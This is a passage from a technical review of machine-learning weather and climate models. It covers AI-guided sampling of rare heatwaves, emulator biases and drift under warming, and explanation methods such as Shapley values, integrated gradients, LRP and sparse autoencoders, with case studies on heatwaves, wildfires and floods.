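The last step keeps the estimate honest. Let $z_i$ be the score of run $i$, measured in standard deviations from the average score, and let $C$ set the strength of the selection. Each run gets a weight $w_i = e^{C z_i}$, and the program makes $w_i/\bar w$ copies of it on average, where $\bar w$ is the average weight. After one round of selection, the estimated probability that the final temperature $A$ exceeds $a$ is

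$$P(A > a) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{A_i > a\}\,\frac{\bar w}{w_i}$$

With $C = 1.6$ and scores that follow a bell curve, the average weight is 3.6. A run two standard deviations above average gets 6.8 copies on average, and each copy counts as 0.15 of a run. A run with an average score has a 28% chance of surviving and counts as 3.6 runs if it does. On average, the copies of each original run count as one run in total, so the selection changes which summers the computer simulates without biasing the estimated probability. In later rounds, the program cancels the previous round's weights before it applies the new ones.

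The method depends on a good score. Earlier climate studies mostly used the current temperature as the score. This works for the average heat of a whole season, because one hot month tends to follow another, but it works badly for a one-week heatwave, because a region can be cool ten days before a high-pressure system settles over it. In PlaSim, the version that used current temperature produced almost no heatwaves beyond the 100-year level, which falsely suggested that heatwaves had an upper limit.

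### Choosing the runs with a learned forecaster

Lancelin and colleagues scored each run by a forecast instead of its current temperature. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and let them diverge for almost three weeks. On 22 July, 27 July and 1 August, the emulator made 100 forecasts from each run, and their average for the target week became the run's score. On 27 July, one run was cool over France, but the emulator predicted rapid warming. The program copied that run many times, and the temperature then rose quickly.

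The emulator only chooses which runs to continue. PlaSim still simulates all the weather, so errors in the emulator make the sampling less efficient but do not bias the probabilities. This explains how the emulator could guide the sampling successfully even though it failed when run on its own.

| Method | Runs | Result for one-week heatwaves |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim, counted directly | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
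| Extreme value fit to PlaSim | 400 | Range contains the right answer, but is up to four times as wide as with AI-guided sampling |
| Sampling by current temperature | 400 | Levels off beyond about 100 years |
| Emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even on a scale of decades |
| AI-guided sampling | 400 | Follows the control runs up to 50,000 years |

AI-guided sampling produced more than 100 times as many examples of 10,000-year events as the same number of ordinary runs. The gain in precision varied more. Over the Midwest, ordinary sampling would have needed over 100 times as many runs to estimate the probability of a 10,000-year event equally well. Over France, it would have needed at most 25 times as many, for events of about 2,500 years, and 10 times as many for the rarest events. By these figures, one AI-guided experiment with 400 runs would estimate the probability of a 2,500-year heatwave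 in France with a typical error of 50%, compared with 250% for 400 ordinary runs. Lancelin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in France to soil moisture, which PlaSim simulates but the emulator does not receive as input.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest events. The 50,000 control runs contain only about five 10,000-year events, so the control estimate has an error of about 45%. Many of the sampled heatwaves are also related. Beyond the 1,000-year level, the diversity of the Midwest runs dropped quickly because more of them descended from the same few ancestors.

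The speed-up also assumes that the emulator's forecasts take no computing time. In this experiment the emulator ran only about ten times as fast as PlaSim, so making 100 forecasts from every run probably took longer than the PlaSim runs themselves. The assumption is more realistic for a detailed climate model, which can be thousands of times slower than its emulator. For testing a learned hazard model, the main benefit is a large set of physically simulated extremes. Lancelin and colleagues suggest using such sets to train and check emulators.

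### Whether large AI ensembles spread realistically

The learned model can also generate the unseen events itself, which takes less computing. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) reports that extreme value fits to huge ensembles from a climate emulator give tightly constrained estimates of very rare rain and heat. Simulating more years reduces the sampling error but not the emulator's own errors, so even a very large ensemble can give a precise but wrong estimate. The PlaSim emulator, for example, gave wrong return periods despite its 50,000 summers.

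The members of an ensemble also need to differ from one another as real weather would. In the atmosphere, even tiny disturbances grow quickly, because small-scale motions such as thunderstorms amplify them and pass them on to larger weather systems. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this growth in physics-based and learned models. In the physics-based models, the smallest initial differences between runs grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in the learned models, differences grew at the same steady rate whatever their starting size.

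Suppose the differences between a learned model's runs double every 1.5 days. Making the initial disturbance 1,000 times smaller then delays the spread by about 15 days, but the delay is much shorter in a physics-based model. A learned ensemble started from tiny disturbances therefore has members that are too alike, which leaves too few independent chances of an extreme. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the two kinds of model behaved similarly for larger disturbances, so an ensemble with starting differences as large as the real uncertainty in the observations could still have a realistic spread.

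They trace the weak response to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but responded weakly to tiny disturbances. A network trained on everything responded much as the true equations do, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. With a 24-hour time step, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but tiny disturbances grew slowly. With a one-hour step, disturbances grew much faster, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

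The feature that makes these models good forecasters may therefore make them worse at generating ensembles from tiny disturbances. This is probably less of a problem for climate emulators that run for decades, because the learned models are still chaotic and their runs eventually separate. For these emulators, it matters more whether each run contains extremes as often as it should.

### How well climate emulators reproduce the tail

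AIMIP, the joint test of climate emulators, provides only indirect evidence on this. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models trained on ERA5. For most variables, the models' day-to-day variability was too low, typically by 2–10%. But for rainfall, all but one of the models that supplied it had too much variability in most wet regions.

A model that slightly underestimates variability underestimates the frequency of extremes by a larger proportion. If daily temperatures follow a bell curve and a model's standard deviation is 2% too small, a day that should occur once in 1,000 days occurs once in about 1,240. If the standard deviation is 10% too small, the day occurs once in about 3,400. The tails of real temperature distributions don't follow a bell curve exactly, so return levels need to be measured directly. AIMIP does not measure them, and the daily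 data from its models cover only about 15 months around 1979 and 2024, far too little to estimate them.

Emulators of a physics-based model are easier to check because the parent model can supply more data. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) reports that an emulator's extreme values for 2080–2100 were mostly within 10% of those in its parent climate model. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (Kwa, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) describes HiRO-ACEv2, which imitates a global model with a 3 km grid using less than a three-hundredth of the computation. One network simulates the weather on a 100 km grid, and a second adds the fine detail. The emulator matches its parent's distributions of rain and wind up to the 99.9999th percentile.

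Only one value in a million exceeds that percentile, but the global grid has 66 million cells, so about 66 cells exceed it at a typical time step. Most of the heaviest rain probably falls in places where heavy rain is common. The parent simulation lasted only 11 years, with nine used for training and one for testing, which is too short to test whether HiRO-ACEv2 gets the 100-year storm right at any one place.

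An emulator can also have the right distribution of daily temperatures for the wrong reasons. Gan Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, tested three versions of the emulator ACE2. The emulators reproduced most of their parents' temperature extremes, but the influence of earlier conditions on their land temperatures faded too soon. In summer, the correlation between one day's temperature anomaly and a later day's fell below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 11 days in ERA5. The summer link between rainfall and evaporation two to four weeks later was also only 17–23% as strong in the emulators as in their parents.

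The likely cause is that these emulators do not simulate soil moisture. Dry soil keeps heating the air for weeks, so an emulator that omits soil moisture could produce the right number of hot days but too few long heatwaves that coincide with drought. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) found errors in the stratosphere too. Most of the eight emulators cooled it although nothing in their inputs would cause cooling, and one reproduced a regular cycle of winds there only during its training years.

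### Rerunning the Oroville storm in other climates

In February 2017, an atmospheric river contributed to damage at the Oroville Dam in California, and over 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, reran this storm in past and future climates with four early learned forecasters, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They changed the temperatures in the atmosphere of 5 February 2017 by the amounts that 20 climate models simulate for pre-industrial times and for the late 21st century under high emissions. They then adjusted moisture and pressure to fit the new temperatures and ran the four forecasters from these altered conditions.

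The learned models simulated 5–6% more water vapour over the dam in the present climate than in the pre-industrial one, matching a physics-based model. But they tended to respond less strongly than that model, especially in the much warmer future climate. The adjustment kept relative humidity constant, which already gives warmer air more water vapour, so the test partly measured whether the models retained moisture they had been given.

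The difference between the present and pre-industrial storms was statistically significant in an AI ensemble of more than 500 members, but not in a physics-based ensemble of just over 20. Large ensembles are appealing for this reason, but significance only means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, not that the model responds correctly to warming.

### Drifting back towards the training climate

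Models drifted towards familiar conditions in other tests too. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) tested AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on forecasts starting from a simulated mid-century climate about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. Global forecast errors stayed small, but over land all three models drifted towards colder conditions like those in their training data. GraphCast's global average looked better partly because it was too warm over the oceans, which offset some of the cold drift over land.

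This drift already affects simulations of the present climate, and it affects some extremes more than others. According to *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025), Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were too cold almost only when they predicted the hottest temperatures, while ACE2 was too cold mainly at the coldest temperatures. An average bias close to zero could therefore hide a large error in forecasts of extreme heat.

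In a harsher AIMIP test, the modellers warmed the whole ocean surface by 2 °C or 4 °C. A physics-based model warms by a similar amount over the sea and by more over land. NeuralGCM-HRD, which combines learned components with equations of motion, and DLESyM, a fully learned model, came fairly close to this. Three of the other emulators cooled the land, which is physically implausible. Henn and colleagues note that such a uniform change lies far outside the training data, and that a model's response to it may not indicate how well the model simulates the present climate. The land cooling is still a good reason not to use those three emulators to estimate future heatwaves.

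Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for AI climate models. Influences such as greenhouse gases must enter the model explicitly enough for a user to vary them independently, and developers must test the model outside its training range, including on extremes. The first requirement is hard to meet with historical data alone. For example, AIMIP's rules forbid carbon dioxide as an input because the gas's concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when past events happened.

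### Correcting an emulator for extreme rain

An emulator trained on simulations of the future has examples of a warmer climate, but it also learns the simulator's errors. Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, tried to correct them by briefly retraining the emulator on historical data. Nobody has observations from a warmer climate, so they first tested the method using a high-resolution climate model, CESM-HR, in place of reality (a perfect-model test).

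The emulator was first trained on past and future simulations from a coarser model, MPI-LR, which produces too little extreme rain. It was then retrained on a single CESM-HR simulation of 1950–2015, using 2,500 training steps compared with about 100,000 in the original training. The short retraining was meant to correct the rainfall without erasing what the emulator had learned about warming. Its rainfall for 2080–2100 was then compared with CESM-HR simulations not used in training, in a climate over 3 °C warmer than the retraining period.

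The distribution of rainfall over land now matched CESM-HR well, including the upper tail. The table shows how much rainfall on the wettest day of the year increases in the tropics for each degree of global warming.

| Model | Increase per °C |
|---|---|
| MPI-LR, used for the original training | 3% |
| Emulator after retraining | 7.7% |
| CESM-HR, standing in for reality | 6.6% |

The retrained emulator slightly overshot the target but came much closer to it than MPI-LR did. It is encouraging that the correction held in a climate the retraining data did not cover, but the result comes from only one pair of models. The emulator still had random errors of up to 10% in extreme rain at single grid cells, so Bouabid and colleagues recommend using it for regions rather than individual places.

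After retraining, extreme rain still intensified most in largely the same places as in MPI-LR. When Bouabid and colleagues retrained the emulator on ERA5 instead, it projected that 10-year rainfall levels in parts of western and central Africa would rise by over 100 mm a day at 3 °C of warming. They caution that this regional pattern may partly come from MPI-LR.

### When the simulator itself is wrong

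Every test in this section that treats a simulation as the truth inherits the simulator's bias. In PlaSim's US Midwest, the hottest target week in the training century averaged 44.3 °C, nights included, far hotter than the real Midwest gets. PlaSim is still useful for comparing sampling methods, since they all sample the same simulated climate. But its return levels should not guide heat planning in Chicago, and Lancelin and colleagues say they did not test how realistic its rare events are.

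Gan Zhang measured how such a bias spreads to an emulator. SHiELD, a physics-based model, had between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many very hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold. An ACE2 emulator trained on SHiELD reproduced the excess, while one with the same design trained on ERA5 generally did not. In a perfect-model test against SHiELD, the first emulator would have scored better for reproducing the excess, even though the excess is unrealistic.

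He also compared different models with a SHiELD simulation across 16 land regions. The table gives the typical differences, in °C, for the hottest 1% of summer days and the coldest 1% of winter days.

| Compared with the first SHiELD simulation | Summer heat | Winter cold |
|---|---|---|
| Second SHiELD simulation | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Two emulators trained on SHiELD | 0.37–0.56 | 0.38–0.69 |
| CAM6, an independent physics-based model | 1.19 | 1.69 |
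| Emulator trained on ERA5 | 1.30 | 2.41 |

The two physics-based models differed from each other at least twice as much as the emulators differed from their parent model. For these moderate extremes, the choice of simulator therefore mattered more than emulation errors, and a test that uses only one simulator leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

An imperfect simulator is usually considered good enough for testing a learned model if testers take two precautions. The first is to compare the simulator's moderate extremes, such as heat or rainfall levels reached about once every five years, with observations, since a 45-year record contains enough of these events. The second is to repeat the test with several simulators that represent clouds, rain and soil differently. If the learned model underestimates rare heat in all of them, the fault is probably in the learned model. If it fails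 in only one, testers need to find out how that simulator differs from the others.

Both checks are necessary but not sufficient. Simulators can share the same faults, particularly when they all use coarse grids and similar approximations for thunderstorms. Two models can also agree on 5-year rainfall but differ greatly on 1,000-year rainfall. A second simulator would help test the projected rainfall increase in western and central Africa. If an emulator first trained on a different climate model gave the same pattern after retraining on ERA5, the pattern would be less likely to come from MPI-LR.

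## Producing an explanation of a model's predictions

Tests on withheld or simulated extremes can show that a model fails, but they seldom show what it relied on. Explanation methods trace a prediction back to the model's inputs or examine its internal calculations. Different methods explain different things, so the choice of method depends on what needs to be explained and to whom.

### Choosing what to explain, and for whom

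A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a 20% chance of fire in one valley on one day. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases, such as which inputs matter most over a whole fire season. Researchers often produce a global explanation by averaging the sizes of many local scores, which discards their signs. An input that raises the predicted risk on some days and lowers it on others will then look important, but the average won't show that its effect changes direction.

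Most explanation methods explain a single number, but a global weather model produces millions. The user therefore has to pick one quantity to explain, such as the average wind energy over a bay. A quantity that combines several outputs can hide detail. In the network that Higgs and colleagues trained on the three-variable Lorenz system, one input had the most influence overall, but largely because of its effect on one of the three outputs.

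The right explanation also depends on the reader. Developers look for faults in the model, and forecasters want to know whether a forecast rests on a plausible weather pattern. A farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of one forecast, while a government setting water policy may need to know how the model behaves in general. Higgs and colleagues doubt that decision-makers and affected communities will use maps of attribution scores.

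### A fire model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of fire on an ordinary day, 3% if it is hot, 5% if it is dry and 20% if it is both. A very small neural network can do this:

$$f(h,d) = 1 + 2h + 4d + 13\,\max(0,\; h+d-1)$$

Here $h$ runs from 0 (ordinary temperature) to 1 (hot), $d$ runs from 0 (ordinary moisture) to 1 (dry), and the result is in percentage points. Heat alone adds 2 points and dryness alone adds 4. The other 13 points of the 19-point rise appear only when heat and dryness occur together, and attribution methods differ in how they divide those 13 points between the two.

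### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method that works with any model. The tester measures the model's error on a test set, shuffles one input among the cases so that each day gets another day's humidity, say, and measures the error again. The importance of input $j$ is the average increase over $K$ shuffles:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(y, f(X^{(j,k)})\big) - L\big(y, f(X)\big)$$

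$L$ is the error score, $y$ the outcomes, $X$ the original inputs, and $X^{(j,k)}$ the inputs after the $k$-th shuffle of input $j$. A small increase in error means that the model can predict nearly as well without that input, perhaps because another input carries the same information.

The score is an average over the whole test set, so an input that matters in only one storm in a thousand can score close to zero. Using an error measure that gives more weight to extremes, such as the threshold-weighted CRPS, would reduce this problem.

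### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline prediction among the inputs. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The formula is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes when input $i$ is added, and averaging that change over every possible order.

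With the ordinary day as the baseline, the fire model has only two orders:

| Order | Heat adds | Dryness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat first | 3 − 1 = 2 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| Dryness first | 20 − 5 = 15 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Average | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The two shares add up to the 19-point rise. Each input's share is its own effect plus half of the 13 points that appear only when the day is both hot and dry. The equal split is a rule of the method and isn't evidence about how fires start. The model would predict a 5% risk for a dry day without heat, not the 11.5% that a reader might expect after subtracting heat's 8.5-point share.

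The number of possible groups of inputs doubles with every added input. The Mediterranean wildfire model of Vu and colleagues takes 24 features on each of 30 days, or 720 inputs, which can form more than $10^{216}$ groups. SHAP, the most common software for calculating Shapley values, therefore uses shortcuts. KernelSHAP samples some of the groups and works with any model, while TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly for decision trees. Higgs and colleagues consider SHAP reasonable for tables with a moderate number of inputs, but computationally demanding for full weather maps.

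### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the prediction would change if one input changed slightly:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the fire model, the gradient for heat is 2 points per unit on an ordinary day and 15 on a hot, dry one. Neural-network software can calculate the gradients for all inputs in a single backward pass, the same procedure it uses in training. This makes gradients practical for global weather models.

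A gradient describes a small change, so it is a poor measure of how much an input contributed. Multiplying each gradient on the hot, dry day by the change in its input gives 15 points for heat and 17 for dryness, which is far more than the 19 points to be explained. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

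On the path from the ordinary day to the hot, dry one, the gradient for heat is 2 over the first half and 15 over the second, so heat gets the average, 8.5 points. The gradients for dryness are 4 and 17, so dryness gets 10.5. These match the Shapley values because heat and dryness enter the combined term in the same way. The two methods can disagree when inputs interact in more complicated ways.

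### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$ in the layer below, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting the two units. The sum in the denominator includes unit $k$'s constant term, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero.

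In the fire network, the unit for combined heat and dryness has 13 points to pass back. On a hot, dry day it receives 1 from heat, 1 from dryness and −1 from its constant, which add up to 1. If $\epsilon$ is zero, heat and dryness each get 13 points and the constant gets −13. Adding their separate effects brings heat to 15 points and dryness to 17, the same values that multiplying the gradient by the input gives.

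Another version of the rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions. The constant then gets none of the 13 points, so heat and dryness receive 6.5 each, for totals of 8.5 and 10.5. Higgs and colleagues say such a rule may suit questions about what drives an extreme event, but it discards evidence against the event, such as wet soil in a fire forecast. Anyone who publishes an LRP map therefore needs to state which rule they used and justify it.

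### Tracing a storm forecast back to its starting state

Meteorologists used gradients long before neural networks. They compute them with an adjoint, a linearised version of a forecast model that runs backwards and shows which parts of the starting state most affect a chosen feature of the forecast. An adjoint takes a lot of work to write and is usually reliable for only a few days ahead. Neural-network software computes the same kind of gradient automatically.

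Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared an AI model's sensitivity to starting conditions with a physics-based model's for cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They ran Nvidia's SFNO for six steps to make a 36-hour forecast, then calculated how the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on each variable at each point in the starting state. The physics-based results came from an earlier study that used the model's adjoint.

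The two maps were very similar. In both, the storm's winds depended most on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide inside an atmospheric river west of Portugal. The learned model's map was smoother and had lower peaks. It also showed sensitivity to conditions high in the atmosphere that has no known physical explanation. The model relied so heavily on the height of pressure surfaces that this partly masked the influence of the other variables.

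A map of gradients predicts how the model's forecast will respond to changes in the starting state, so Baño-Medina and colleagues tested it by making such changes. They altered the starting state in the direction of the gradients, by amounts comparable to ordinary analysis errors (at most about 1 °C and 1 m/s). The forecast kinetic energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in places, compared with values above 200 in the original forecast, and fell by about as much when they reversed the changes. Moving the same changes 20° west had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the gradients describe the model correctly for this storm. The evidence that the model learned the right physics is weaker, because the comparison with the adjoint was visual and covered only one storm, which was also in SFNO's training data.

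Gradients can also help diagnose a bad forecast. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) traces errors in forecasts of Hurricane Ian 6 to 12 days ahead. The gradients implied that the forecast would have been better if the jet stream had been slightly further south in the starting state. This calculation requires data on the weather that followed, so it can't be used to correct a live forecast.

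### Perturbation experiments

Changing the input and rerunning the model is slower than calculating a gradient, but it also shows the effect of large changes. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) looks for the changes to a starting state, within a size limit, that most alter a typhoon's forecast track. The experimenters applied these changes separately to the storm's core, its near surroundings and the rest of the map. The most influential region differed among the three typhoons they tested, so an explanation of one storm's track may not apply to another.

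The search for the most effective change can also find a quirk of the network. To study weather control, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, tried to reduce the rain in GenCast's forecasts of 219 extreme events from 2022 by slightly changing the wind and temperature. When a program searched directly for the best changes, the rain almost vanished from the target area, in some cases without increasing anywhere nearby. That is physically unrealistic, especially as the program had not changed the humidity. A second method steered GenCast while it generated the atmospheric state, which kept the state closer to realistic weather. This method removed less rain, and some of that rain fell in neighbouring areas instead.

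### Searching for readable features inside a weather model

Attribution methods link inputs to outputs without describing the steps between them, so some researchers look at the network's internal numbers. GraphCast has 16 processing layers, each with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

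A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the version that MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used for GraphCast, the 512 numbers $v$ at one point become

$$v \approx b + \sum_{k=1}^{4096} z_k\,d_k, \qquad \text{with at most 32 of the } z_k \text{ nonzero}$$

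Each $d_k$ is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers that defines a feature, $z_k$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training finds the patterns that best reproduce the original numbers. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

MacMillan and Ouellette found features that matched tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and rainfall belts. Two features followed the seasonal extent of polar sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. The best cyclone feature had an F1 score of 0.48 against a hand-labelled dataset, compared with 0.01 for the best of the original numbers. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Some features only reflected the layout of GraphCast's internal grid. Features from an untrained copy of GraphCast also followed daily and seasonal cycles, so a seasonal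 cycle alone is not evidence of learning.

They then changed the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Strengthening the feature produced a stronger hurricane and weakening it produced a weaker one, and the other cyclones they tried responded similarly. Wind and pressure stayed roughly in balance for moderate changes, but raising the feature by 50% made the storm grow unrealistically. The experiment shows that GraphCast uses this feature when it forecasts a storm's strength, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

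More than one GraphCast feature carries information about hurricanes. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting values and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018–2019. The F1 score for the best feature's overlap with the storms' positions ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. In each autoencoder, several features carried information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure pattern, but the features and their ranking changed from one run to the next. The presence of several cyclone-related features is therefore more reproducible than any single feature.

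The best feature was weak and patchy while Hurricane Dorian was forming in 2019, and matched the storm well only once it was intense. It would have given forecasters little help in checking whether GraphCast had detected the storm at the stage when early warning is most useful.

Researchers are still changing the method. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) gives each of the autoencoder's features its own adjustable response curve. It reports that 95.2% of the features became active in a weather model called SONNY, though an active feature may still be impossible to interpret.

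### Models that are readable by design

A model that people can read directly needs no separate explanation method. In an additive model, each input has its own curve, and the prediction is the sum of the curves. For a probability $p$, the usual form is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_n(x_n)$$

A reader can plot each curve $s_i$ to see the effect of that input at every value. Logistic regression is the special case in which the curves are straight lines.

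Additive models leave out interactions. One that matches the fire example on ordinary days, days that are only hot and days that are only dry gives about 14% instead of 20% on a day that is both hot and dry, so it underestimates the risk on the most dangerous day. Adding a term for heat and dryness together solves this, and a reader can still plot that term. But 24 inputs form 276 pairs, and a model with a term for every pair would be hard to read.

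Even simpler models can be useful. Higgs and colleagues describe a scheme for predicting the rapid intensification of tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific. It counts how many of twelve measurements, such as those of the storm's state and surroundings, fall within ranges that favoured intensification in past storms. A forecaster can see which conditions a storm meets, although a count is unlikely to capture complicated interactions.

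Hybrids are partly readable. In a hybrid river model, the equations track water in the soil and the channel, and a network sets quantities such as how quickly the soil drains. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - E - kS$$

where $S$ is the stored water, $P$ is rain and snowmelt, $E$ is evaporation and $kS$ is the flow into the river. A hydrologist can check whether the simulated soil was already full before a flood. The reason why the network chose a particular $k$ remains hidden.

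The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies by task. The hybrid river model of Baste and colleagues was slightly less accurate than the LSTM on ordinary tests, while logistic regression matched boosted trees on the Palisades Fire when the test areas were separate from the training areas. A readable model may therefore lose little accuracy when it is used in a new place.

Vu and colleagues report a larger gap. In the Mediterranean, their best neural network predicted 87.5% of cases correctly and their random forest 77.2%. In California the figures were 78.7% and 76.3%, a difference of about six cases in a test set of 250. Their forest is too large to read in practice, though, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much accuracy a small, readable model would lose.

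### Heatwave precursors in Indochina

Wei, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *XAI4Extremes*, used explanations to look for early signs of dry-season heatwaves in Indochina. They took 120 heatwaves and 600 ordinary cases from ERA5 data for 1959–2022, and trained a neural network to tell them apart from maps of 23 weather variables over the preceding seven days. They compared four attribution methods and chose integrated gradients.

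The temperature about 11–12 km above the ground was among the most important inputs, and its importance grew over the decades. Wei and colleagues suggest that warm air at that height suppresses rising air and cloud formation, so more sunlight heats the ground. They also suggest that climate change may have strengthened this effect.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for a trend is thin. The researchers explained only the heatwaves the network predicted correctly. According to their published detection rates, that was 62 of the 120, with 9 to 16 in each of the five periods they compared. The 58 missed heatwaves may have had different causes. Integrated gradients also scale an input's score by its distance from the baseline, so a general warming of the upper air could raise the score of upper-air temperatures even if the network used them the same way throughout. However, temperatures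 near the ground also rose strongly before heatwaves, and their scores showed no comparable trend.

Materia and colleagues describe earlier studies that combined random forests with explanation tools to examine predictions of hot and cold extremes weeks ahead. In these studies, the models learned relationships that climatologists already knew.

### Wildfires in the Mediterranean and California

Vu and colleagues applied SHAP to their wildfire models and plotted each feature's score for each day. In the Mediterranean, the most important features were air temperature, humidity, land surface temperature and rain, and the last five or six days before the prediction mattered most. In California, temperature and the season were most important. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, identified broadly the same main weather inputs.

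They also tested the ranking by retraining one of the networks on fewer features. The table shows its accuracy in the Mediterranean.

| Features used | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 73.9% |
| 10 | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| All 24 | 87.2% | 87.2% |

The ranking is informative, since the highest-ranked features did better each time. But the ten lowest-ranked features were only 3.8 percentage points behind the ten highest, so a low SHAP score does not mean that a feature is useless. Many weather and land variables vary together, and a network can use one in place of another.

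Two details make the physical interpretation less certain. The soil moisture index lowered the predicted fire risk on average in one network and raised it in another, although the two networks' accuracies were within a percentage point. Land-surface temperatures, which ranked among the main drivers, were missing from about a third of the entries, and Vu and colleagues filled the gaps with averages. Satellites usually cannot measure these temperatures through cloud, so the network may have used the filled-in values as a sign of overcast sky. As in the heatwave study, the explanations covered only events that the models had predicted correctly, so they cannot help a fire service understand why a model missed a fire.

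### Floods

*Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* applies SHAP to an LSTM that predicts floods from the previous 365 days of weather and fixed features of each river basin. For every prediction, SHAP gives each feature a score on each day, which is too much for a person to read. The method therefore condenses the scores over time and groups predictions with similar scores.

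Grouping predictions by their SHAP scores instead of by weather separates cases that have similar weather but different scores. For the same heavy rain, the LSTM may predict a flood in a city, where the ground absorbs little water, and almost no change in a river surrounded by sandy soil. Grouping by rainfall would put these cases together. With groups based on scores, a hydrologist could review a few types of flood prediction, such as those driven by recent rain or by months of wet weather, instead of thousands of separate tables. However, any errors in the SHAP scores will carry over to the groups.

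Higgs and colleagues review two studies of water on land. In one, researchers used SHAP on an LSTM trained to imitate a physics-based model of soil water. The importance of some inputs changed abruptly past certain thresholds, which the researchers linked to separate parts of a catchment beginning to drain together. This matters for floods because runoff can increase sharply once the ground is wet enough. In the other study, LRP showed that a modified LSTM for daily river flow gave more weight to rainfall than a standard one did. The researchers took this as a sign that the modified model was more physically meaningful, but river flow can also depend on snowmelt and stored water, so more weight on rainfall is not always an improvement.

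## Checking explanations and what they can justify

An explanation of a flood or heatwave forecast is useful only if it describes what the model actually computes, a property researchers call fidelity. An explanation can have fidelity even if the model has learned the wrong physics, in which case the explanation should look wrong. A strange attribution map can therefore come from a fault in the model or in the explanation, and a sensible-looking map does not rule out either.

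### Why fidelity is hard to measure

Forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that follows, but they have no similar check for an explanation, because nobody knows in advance how much each input contributed to a large network's output. Researchers therefore often check only whether an explanation looks reasonable. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, object that people's sense of a good explanation is subjective. For example, an attribution map that highlights a cat's ears does not prove that the network used the ears to recognise the cat, even if that explanation seems right to a person.

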